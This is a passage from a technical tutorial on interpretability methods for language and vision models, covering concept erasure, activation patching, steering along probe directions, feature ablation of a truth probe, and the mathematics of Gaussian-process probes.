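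A probe trained to predict z has access only to s, so it is right 90% of the time. The mean of s is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. To make the means equal, LEACE has to replace s with its overall average, 0, for every statement. The model then gives all statements the same answer, which matches its original answer for only half of them.

The two amnesic controls don't reveal the mistake. Deleting a random direction in a large hidden state would hardly affect s. If we append the correct value of z and retrain the output layer, the model again gives its original answer 90% of the time. The model never represented truth, since true and false statements with the same s have identical hidden states, but the experiment still seems to show that the model uses it.

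A better dataset would reveal this. If half of the familiar statements and half of the unfamiliar ones were true, both class means would be 0, the probe would score 50%, and LEACE would delete nothing. But the researcher has to suspect s to build such a dataset.

If s has labels, another option is to remove only the differences in z that remain among inputs with the same s. He, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted LEACE to do this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, aiming to protect patients' privacy. They tested it on chest X-rays, where 88% of images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without a tube. Hiding the tube with ordinary LEACE made collapsed lungs harder for linear classifiers to detect, and the new version recovered most of that loss. He and colleagues also prove that when two such labels are associated, any method that hides one from linear probes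 both overall and within each class of the other also destroys the linear signal for the other.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score interventions on two criteria. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes.)

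To measure both, they train separate validation probes on unmodified hidden states, using data in which the target property and the other property are independent. After the deletion of a property with k values, the validation probe should give each value the same probability. Completeness is

1 − [k/(k − 1)] × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other property, divided by the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an intervention that does nothing gets no credit for leaving other properties alone.

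They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the subject determines whether the verb is "locks" or "lock". The target was the subject's number, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap. These are some of the results for the last layer, each at the strength that gave the best reliability:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
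|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (deletes) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (deletes) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (replaces, linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (replaces, nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Beyond a certain strength, every method became less selective as it removed the property more completely. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain that this matters for removal tests because a weak intervention may leave the property in place, while a strong one may damage so much else that nobody can tell why the output changed.

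AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes each hidden state to the other side of their boundaries, so that the probes classify a singular subject as plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that replacing a property works better than removing it because replacement produces a state that could come from a real sentence, whereas no English sentence has a subject without number. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer replacement method also reached perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Activation patching goes further and replaces activations with those from a run on a different input.

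The low completeness of deletion is partly a result of how Canby and colleagues measure it. In the truth example, the probe gave every statement a probability of 27% after the projection, so it could no longer distinguish true statements from false ones. The formula still gives a completeness of only 0.54, because full completeness requires a probability of 50%. A validation probe can remain confident after the information is gone because its training data didn't include states altered in this way.

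### Interpreting a removal test

If a deletion leaves the output unchanged, that is good evidence that the rest of the model doesn't depend on the deleted directions for those inputs, because INLP tends to delete too much. The property could still matter in a nonlinear form or at another layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so the model had made most of the information linearly readable again. Deleting phrase boundaries made no difference at the last layer, but deleting them from some middle layers reduced BERT's accuracy when the word was masked. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer depend on them by the last.

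If the output changes more than it does after a random deletion of similar size, the model depends on something in the deleted directions. A researcher also has to rule out correlated features before concluding that the model depends on the intended property. The kind of error can help identify what was removed. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT replaced 3,982 with nouns or verbs, up from 200 before the removal. General damage would not obviously produce this pattern, but a feature that only distinguishes grammatical words from content words could.

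Kumar and colleagues recommend trying a removal method on a model known not to use the property. If the method changes that model's behaviour, a similar change in BERT is not evidence that BERT uses the property.

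## Swapping and steering activations

A researcher can change a property in a hidden state instead of deleting it. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, while steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden state, often one taken from a probe.

### Copying activations between runs

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting some activations, such as the hidden state at one layer and position, with the saved ones. If the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" to "Paris", the copied activations carry information about the landmark that later layers use. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where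 the model holds that information.

Patching can only locate what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the experiment can't show where the model represents which language a prompt is in. To test that, the researcher could copy activations from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro".

The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a model answers correctly only if two components, A and B, both carry the right signal. Copying A from a successful run into a failing one changes nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying A from the failing run into the successful one breaks the answer. If either component were enough on its own, the results would be reversed. Copying into a failing run therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying into a successful run tests whether it is necessary to maintain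 it. If copying in one direction has no effect, the model may still use the component.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to choose where to train truth probes. They gave the language model LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and copied in hidden states from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Three groups of hidden states pushed the answer from FALSE towards TRUE: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those from which the model produces its answer. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the second group, where the model has read the whole claim but not yet started to answer. These hidden states affect the answer, but a patch copies everything that differs between the two statements, not just their truth.

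### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching and probing in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. An additional class token gathers information from the patches, and the network classifies the image from that token's final hidden state. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles in synthetic images with 1 to 10 objects. They used 1,000 images, a quarter of them for testing, and the model learned to count without error.

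The patching experiments used pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and a copy without B. Object A looks the same and is in the same place in both images. Copying A's hidden state from the two-object run into the one-object run at a middle layer changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. A's hidden state must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image. Linear probes recovered the count poorly from these middle-layer object tokens. In the final layers, they recovered it from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Similarly, probes on the class token reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

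Some of this follows from the architecture. The model computes its answer from the class token alone, so the object tokens cannot affect the answer once the class token has stopped reading from them. In the middle layers, attention may still be writing new information from the object tokens into the class token, which would overwrite a patched count. The lack of effect there shows only that the patched count did not determine the answer. The network may still use the class token's earlier contents.

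The low probe scores in the middle layers are also ambiguous. The probes were trained on 750 images, each with a hidden state of 768 numbers, so they could have fitted any labels, and more data might have raised their test scores. The patching results, however, suggest that the object tokens held only a rough count. Copying a rectangle's hidden state from a three-object run into a run with the rectangle alone raised the answer to 2, but never to 3. Huang and Chang tested only 20 pairs of images and one trained network, so it isn't clear how general the pattern is.

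Larger models can show a similar mismatch. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but the direction whose removal specifically harmed spatial reasoning was in the generation pathway. Removing directions from the understanding pathway harmed performance more broadly, so the models may still use the spatial information there.

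### Steering with a probe's direction

Steering changes a hidden state h to

h′ = h + a v

where v is a direction and a is the strength of the push. The linear edits to Othello-GPT's board worked this way. An obvious choice for v is the probe's weights, but the best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it.

In the network that represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the probe for "cat" is (1, −1). Adding half of its weights, (0.5, −0.5), raises the probe's score by 1, as much as the presence of "cat" would. But (0.5, −0.5) equals (1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1), so adding it also lowers "happy" by 0.5. If the two features are independent, the difference between the class means is (1, 0), and adding it changes only "cat".

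Marks and Tegmark compared these two choices in LLaMA-2. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement would give it the average true statement's probe score. They then added the direction to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it labelled false ones. Each cell lists the effect on false statements first, then on true ones.

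| Training data | Direction | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |
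| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but on the 13B model the mean difference steered much more strongly than the logistic direction. Most of this gap disappeared on the 70B model. Part of the gap may come from the size of the intervention, because this scaling makes the logistic direction a projection of the mean difference, and a projection can't be longer than the original vector.

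The directions in the last row of the table came from nonfactual text that ended in a likely or unlikely word, yet they still moved the model's judgements of truth. In the Spanish dataset, true statements are also more probable, so steering towards plausible text could have a similar effect to steering towards truth. Adding negated statements to the training data, where truth and probability tend to diverge, gave the strongest results on the 13B model. This suggests that the resulting directions captured more than plausibility.

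Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made the sizes of the pushes comparable. They tested a family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

where δ is the mean difference, Σ measures how the hidden states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes the direction adjust strongly for variation within the classes, while a very large λ gives the mean difference. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

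In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them worked better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

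A probe's own direction can still be good enough for steering. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a probe predicted a model's final answer, and steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering along orthogonal directions. The orthogonal directions also flipped some answers, so steering experiments need this comparison as a control.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

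In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could correct hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. They put 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and trained probes to detect wrong answers. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. They then steered each model at one layer, just before it began to answer, at six strengths. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

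The steering direction was the difference between the class means, so reusing the probe's weights can't be the reason. However, the probes were weak, and in five of the seven models the model's own confidence predicted errors better than the probe did. Steering at more layers or positions might also have worked better.

At least some of the failures have a simpler explanation. A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones across hundreds of questions doesn't encode which person or city answers a particular question. If the model doesn't know the answer, steering its activations towards "correct" can't supply it.

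Another experiment by Sadeghi and Becker fits this explanation. They steered three models towards "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions, with "I don't know" as an allowed answer. Steering raised the share of wrong answers that became "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points among answers that the models rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points among answers that they usually repeated. When a model had answered a question correctly in at least one of five other attempts, steering corrected 3% to 11% of its wrong answers, compared with 6% to 9% for a random direction. Steering towards "unknown" thus clearly affected whether the models answered, but had little effect on whether they found the right answer.

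*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including a correctness probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters. None consistently improved the model's answers to new questions, although the evaluations were small.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, some parts of that direction may matter much more than others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, built with a method from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. When the model was told to answer incorrectly about whether statements were true or false,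 the probe still separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking was based on how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights. The other used gradients to estimate how strongly a tiny change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common, though random rankings would share 0.02 on average.

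They then ablated features by subtracting their contributions from the hidden state, and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Projecting out the probe's entire direction flipped 18%, so the direction as a whole did affect the model's answers.

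The small overlap between the lists is weaker evidence about the probe than it may seem. A gradient only predicts the effect of a tiny change, and the top 16 features on the gradient list flipped just 5% of answers. The probe's list ignored how active each feature was, so it could include features that were almost never active and contributed little to the probe's scores. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to those scores, ablating them flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 12.1% for the shared features. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features affect the model's answers, but the features that drive the probe's scores can have a large effect.

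In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. The study covers one main probe at one layer of one model, with one sparse autoencoder, so the percentages may not hold for other probes.

### When a patch creates its own effect

A patch can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is

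y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output does not depend on the first number, h₁. The second, h₂, is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would change the output if it weren't. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

With x = 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in activations from a run with x = 3, whose hidden state is (3, 0, 3), but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The difference between the two states is (2, 0, 2), and its component along that direction is (1, 1, 0). The patched state is therefore (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch makes the network behave as if its input were 3 without changing h₃. It does this by using the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂.

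Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the right name. They used an algorithm to search one MLP layer, a block that processes each token separately, for the direction that would most change the answer when patched. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, although patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. For a direction in the main hidden state that they considered genuine, the same removal lowered the effect only from 141% to 128%.

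Researchers disagree about what such results mean. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues disputed how common dormant pathways are in practice, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that Wu and colleagues consider such effects potentially meaningful. A patch along one direction can also have a larger effect than a patch of the whole state without being an illusion. Patching Makelov and colleagues' genuine direction had an effect of 141%, compared with 124% for patching the whole state.

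An ordinary probe is less vulnerable to this problem than a direction chosen for its effect on the output. In the tiny network, h₂ never varies, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights would give h₂ zero weight. The risk returns if a researcher adjusts the probe's direction until steering works.

The network also doesn't produce the patched state (2, 1, 1) for any input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside their natural distribution. Copying a complete hidden state from a real run reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the copied state may not fit with the rest of the run.

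The effect of a patch may also depend on the rest of the model's activity. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when another component fails. In one study, these made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Patching one component at a time can therefore understate its importance. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) propose measuring a component's effect twice, once with an earlier component unchanged and once with it altered. For one pair of components in the name task on GPT-2 small, the effect changed by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. Single patches were a good guide there, but Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

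### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should match their claims to a hierarchy of causal questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

- **Association:** a probe can show that refusal is decodable from a layer. It cannot show that the layer computes refusal.
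- **Intervention:** patching or steering can show that changing the activations there changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. It cannot show that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect extends to new prompts.
- **Counterfactual:** the question is what change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it in fact obeyed. An average effect over many prompts doesn't answer this.

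Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They based this judgment on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning to make a causal claim.

Counterfactual questions are easier to answer for a neural network than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one hidden state changed. This shows what the change does to that run, but not that the change corresponds to a concept such as truth or refusal. Joshi and colleagues therefore call a successful steering direction a "control handle", which may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut. They think more evidence is needed to claim that the model itself computes with that direction as a variable, such as evidence that the direction works on other kinds of input, affects only the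 intended property and combines predictably with other changes. Marks and Tegmark provide some of this evidence for truth. Their directions trained on statements about cities also worked on statements about Spanish words, but they did not separate truth from related properties such as being commonly believed.

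## How a Gaussian-process probe works

Patching and steering test whether a model uses a piece of information, but they don't fix another weakness of ordinary probes. An output of 0.5 can mean either that the label is fuzzy or that the probe has too little evidence.

Logistic regression produces one set of weights, although with few examples many other sets would fit about as well. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps all the plausible classifiers and gives each a probability. If these classifiers give an input very different scores, there is little evidence about how to classify it, and if they all give it about 0.5, the label is ambiguous for that input. Like an ordinary probe, GPP needs only hidden states and labels.

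### Gaussian processes

GPP requires a probability distribution over functions, and a Gaussian process is the standard one. A normal distribution describes one unknown number by its mean and variance. For two unknown numbers we also need their covariance, which measures how strongly they vary together. A Gaussian process describes an unknown function f by giving a mean for its value at every possible input and a covariance for its values at every pair of inputs. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution.

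Two functions determine a Gaussian process. The mean function μ(a) is the expected value of f at input a before any data are observed. The kernel k(a, a′) is the covariance between f(a) and f(a′), so k(a, a) is the variance at a. A large positive k(a, a′) means the function probably has similar values at the two inputs, and zero means the two values are independent.

Learning from data means conditioning on it. Suppose we measure f at a₁ and get y₁, with normally distributed noise of variance n₁. The distribution of f at any input a is still normal, with

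mean = μ(a) + [k(a, a₁) / (k(a₁, a₁) + n₁)] × (y₁ − μ(a₁))

variance = k(a, a) − k(a, a₁)² / (k(a₁, a₁) + n₁)

For example, suppose the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and we measure a value of 2 at a₁ with a noise variance of 0.25. At an input whose covariance with a₁ is 0.8, the mean rises to 0.8/1.25 × 2 = 1.28 and the variance falls to 1 − 0.64/1.25, or about 0.49. At an input whose covariance with a₁ is 0, the mean and variance don't change.

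With many measurements, the same formulas hold with matrices in place of the single numbers:

mean = μ(a) + kᵀ(K + N)⁻¹(y − μ)

variance = k(a, a) − kᵀ(K + N)⁻¹k

Here k is the vector of covariances between a and each measured input, K is the matrix of covariances among the measured inputs, and N is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. The vectors y and μ are the measurements and their prior means.

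### From a Beta prior to two latent functions

These formulas apply to measurements with normal noise, but a probe's labels are all 0 or 1. The usual Gaussian process classifier passes f through the logistic function σ and uses σ(f) as the probability that the label is 1. The distribution of f given the labels is then no longer normal, so software must approximate it iteratively.

GPP adapts a method from Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, that needs less computation than full Gaussian process classification. The method converts each label into real numbers with suitable noise, then applies ordinary Gaussian process regression. On nine datasets with up to 4 million training examples, its performance tended to fall between that of full classification and that of regression on the raw labels. It was orders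 of magnitude faster than full classification.

In GPP, g(a) is the probability that an input with hidden state a has a positive label. Before any data, g(a) follows a Beta(ε, ε) distribution, whose density is proportional to

g^(ε−1) × (1 − g)^(ε−1)

With ε = 1, every value of g between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Larger values of ε concentrate the distribution around 0.5. Smaller values concentrate it near 0 and 1, which suits properties with clear labels. Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.1.

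The Beta distribution is convenient because updating it with data only requires addition. For a coin with a Beta(α, β) prior, each head adds 1 to α and each tail adds 1 to β. GPP adds s instead of 1, where s is at least 1 and sets the weight of each label. A single positive label at a therefore changes Beta(ε, ε) to Beta(ε + s, ε).

This rule covers one input at a time, and a probe has to generalise to others. To link inputs through a kernel, GPP rewrites the Beta variable as a ratio of two independent Gamma variables:

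g = t_α / (t_α + t_β), with t_α ~ Gamma(α, 1) and t_β ~ Gamma(β, 1)

A Gamma(α, 1) variable is always positive, and its mean and variance both equal α. GPP replaces it with a log-normal variable, meaning one whose logarithm is normally distributed. If the logarithm has mean m and variance v, the log-normal variable has mean e^(m + v/2) and variance (e^v − 1)e^(2m + v). Setting both equal to α gives

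v = log(1/α + 1) and m = log α − v/2

Because the logarithms f_α = log t_α and f_β = log t_β are now normal, each can be a Gaussian process. The ratio becomes

g = e^(f_α) / (e^(f_α) + e^(f_β)) = σ(f), with f = f_α − f_β

Both processes start with the variance v = log(1/ε + 1) and the constant mean log ε − v/2. In their difference f, the means cancel and the variances add, so f starts with mean 0 and variance 2v.

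Milios and colleagues note that the log-normal approximation is imperfect when the Gamma parameter is small, as it is here. A Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution puts 81% of its probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, but the approximation with ε = 0.1 puts only 32% there, so it corresponds to a much weaker belief in clear labels than the Beta prior does. At ε = 1, the approximation puts 94% of the probability between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 80% for the flat Beta(1, 1) distribution. Wang and colleagues advise plotting the curves and, if necessary, using a different ε in the formulas from the one in the intended Beta prior. However, even ε = 0.01 raises the probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 only from 32% to 47%.

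### Labels as noisy measurements

Each label counts as one measurement of f_α and one of f_β. For a positive label, GPP enters these values:

| | Measured value | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| f_α | log(ε + s) − v′/2 | v′ = log(1/(ε + s) + 1) |
| f_β | log ε − v/2 | v = log(1/ε + 1) |

With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, a positive label is a precise measurement of f_α at 1.54 (noise variance 0.18) and an imprecise measurement of f_β at −3.50 (noise variance 2.40). Since −3.50 is also the prior mean, the measurement of f_β on its own lowers the variance of f_β but leaves its mean unchanged. A negative label swaps the values for f_α and f_β.

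We can now apply the regression formulas to f_α and f_β separately. The mean of f is the mean of f_α minus the mean of f_β, and the variance of f is the sum of their variances. The result is exact for the converted labels and needs no iterative training.

In ordinary Gaussian-process regression, the variance depends on where the measurements are but not on their values. In GPP, each measurement's label determines how noisy it is, so the variance depends on the labels too.

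### The cosine kernel

The kernel determines how a label for one hidden state affects predictions for others. Milios and colleagues used the squared exponential kernel, under which similarity falls with distance. Wang and colleagues use a scaled cosine. They append a 1 to each hidden state, as a linear probe does for its constant, and take the cosine of the angle between the two extended lists:

k(a, a′) = v × (a · a′ + 1) / [√(‖a‖² + 1) × √(‖a′‖² + 1)]

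Here ‖a‖ is the length of the hidden state. The cosine between a list and itself is 1, so k(a, a) = v, as the Beta prior requires.

Wang and colleagues print this formula with ‖a‖ in place of ‖a‖², which breaks that requirement. For a hidden state with ‖a‖ = 10, their formula gives k(a, a) = v × 101/11, about nine times too large. They also print a version written in terms of weights, which divides by ‖a‖ + 1 and gives 0.83v for the same hidden state. Dividing by √(‖a‖² + 1) instead makes the two versions agree and fits their description of the kernel as a cosine.

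This kernel is equivalent to a distribution over linear probes. Let ψ(a) be the extended hidden state (a, 1) multiplied by √v / √(‖a‖² + 1). If W is a list of independent random weights, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance between W · ψ(a) and W · ψ(a′) is ψ(a) · ψ(a′), which is exactly the cosine kernel. The function f is therefore

f(a) = W · ψ(a) = √v × (w · a + b) / √(‖a‖² + 1)

where W consists of weights w and a constant b. Before any data, each weight of f has mean 0 and variance 2, because f is the difference between two such functions. After conditioning on the labels, the weights still have a joint normal distribution, with a mean and covariance that GPP can calculate directly.

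Each draw of W from that distribution gives a different linear probe with the boundary w · a + b = 0. These probes differ from the usual linear probe only in dividing the score by roughly the length of the hidden state. Wang and colleagues justify the choice by pointing out that each unit in a network's next layer also starts from a weighted sum of activations plus a constant.

### Judged probability, episteme and alea

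For any hidden state, GPP produces a normal distribution for f, and the logistic function turns it into a distribution for g. Three numbers summarise the result.

The judged probability is the average of g:

E[g(a)] = E[1 / (1 + e^(−f(a)))]

It corresponds to an ordinary probe's output. (The published formula has a minus sign in the denominator, which contradicts the paper's own definition of g.)

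Episteme measures how settled g is. It is the negative entropy of the distribution of g:

episteme = −H[g(a)] = ∫ p(g) log p(g) dg

If f has mean m and variance V, this equals

m + 2E[log(1 + e^(−f))] − ½ log(2πeV)

Because g lies between 0 and 1, episteme has a minimum of 0, which it reaches when all values of g are equally likely. It has no upper limit, since the distribution of g can become arbitrarily narrow.

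Alea measures how fuzzy the label is. It is the average entropy of the label when g is known:

alea = E[−g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g)]

These formulas use natural logarithms, so alea ranges from 0, when g is certain to be 0 or 1, to log 2 ≈ 0.69, when g is certain to be 0.5. The three averages have no simple closed form, but each involves only one normally distributed number, so a computer can estimate it quickly by sampling.

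### A worked example

Let ε = 0.1 and s = 5, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and suppose that all the examples and the new input have the same hidden state. Every entry of the kernel is then v = log 11 = 2.398.

Before any data, f has mean 0 and variance 2 × 2.398 = 4.80. One positive label then measures f_α at 1.540, which is 5.041 above its prior mean of −3.502, apart from rounding. The noise variance is 0.179, so f_α moves up by

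2.398 / (2.398 + 0.179) × 5.041 = 4.69

and its variance falls to 0.167. The mean of f_β does not change, but its variance halves to 1.199. The mean of f is therefore 4.69 and its variance 0.167 + 1.199 = 1.37.

After a negative label is added, each function has one precise and one vague measurement. By symmetry, f_α and f_β have the same mean, so f has mean 0. Each function's variance is the reciprocal of 1/2.398 + 1/0.179 + 1/2.398, which is 0.156, so the variance of f is 0.31.

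| Labels so far | Mean of f | Variance of f | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| One positive | 4.69 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 3.15 | 0.08 |
| One positive, one negative | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The judged probability is 0.5 both with no labels and with two conflicting ones, but episteme and alea differ. With no labels, episteme is close to its minimum. With two conflicting labels, episteme is higher and alea is close to its maximum of 0.69, as it should be for a fuzzy label. GPP would distinguish the newcomer from the neighbour in the commuting example in the same way.

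The second label adds evidence but lowers episteme from 3.15 to 0.63, because episteme measures the spread of g rather than of f. The logistic function is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1, so a wide range of f there becomes a narrow range of g. When the second label moves the mean of f back to 0, g spreads out again, even though the variance of f has fallen from 1.37 to 0.31. A high episteme can therefore come partly from g being close to 0 or 1, and not only from the amount of evidence the probe has.

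The variance of f is a better guide to the amount of evidence, since an extra label can never increase it. Wang and colleagues use this variance instead of episteme to detect inputs unlike the training examples, and *GPax*, Google Research's code library for the method, includes advice to do the same.

Another measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the label and g, which Depeweg and colleagues used for Bayesian neural networks in 2018. It equals the entropy of the judged probability minus alea. In the example, it is 0.25 with no labels and about 0.01 after the positive label. It also rises slightly, to 0.035, when the conflicting label is added, but stays far below its starting value.

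### Predictions for other hidden states

When hidden states are long, their similarity under a cosine kernel depends almost entirely on direction. Two states that point the same way, with lengths 10 and 20, have a cosine of 0.999 after the 1 is appended. GPP would give them nearly the same predictions, so it would largely miss a property that a model stores as the length of its hidden states.

After the single positive label in the example, the judged probability at another hidden state depends on its cosine with the labelled one:

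| Cosine | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.02 |

An input is unfamiliar to GPP if its hidden state is at right angles to the labelled ones, regardless of its distance from them. At a cosine of −1, episteme is just as high as at the labelled input. One positive example is enough for GPP to classify a hidden state pointing the opposite way as negative with high confidence, even if no example has come from that region. This happens because GPP uses linear functions, which must fall in one direction if they rise in the other.

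Like other linear probes, GPP can only separate labels with a flat boundary, because the judged probability is above 0.5 exactly when the mean of f is above 0, and the mean of f is 0 along a flat surface. In the exclusive-or problem, with ten labelled examples at the centre of each of the four clusters and the same settings as before, the mean of f is 0 everywhere. At each centre, the judged probability is 0.5, episteme is 1.00 and alea is 0.68. These values suggest a fuzzy label, although the hidden state determines the label completely. High alea can therefore mean either that the label varies or that no linear probe can predict it. Using a nonlinear kernel is one way to check which explanation applies.

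### Choosing ε and s

The two settings determine how quickly GPP becomes confident. In the following table, ε is 0.1 and all examples share one hidden state. The middle column gives the range that contains g with 95% probability after one positive and one negative label. The last column gives the value that the judged probability approaches as the number of labels grows, if 75% are positive.

| s | Judged probability after one positive label | Range of g after two conflicting labels | Limit when 75% of labels are positive |
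|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.14–0.86 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.69 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.52 |

A larger s makes the distribution of g narrower for the same data. With s = 100, two conflicting labels concentrate it near 0.5, which would normally take far more evidence. Wang and colleagues assume that each label is an independent toss of a coin with bias g. Under that assumption, Bayes' rule adds 1 per label, as Milios and colleagues do. Setting s to 5 counts each label as five, so episteme depends on the choice of s as well as the data.

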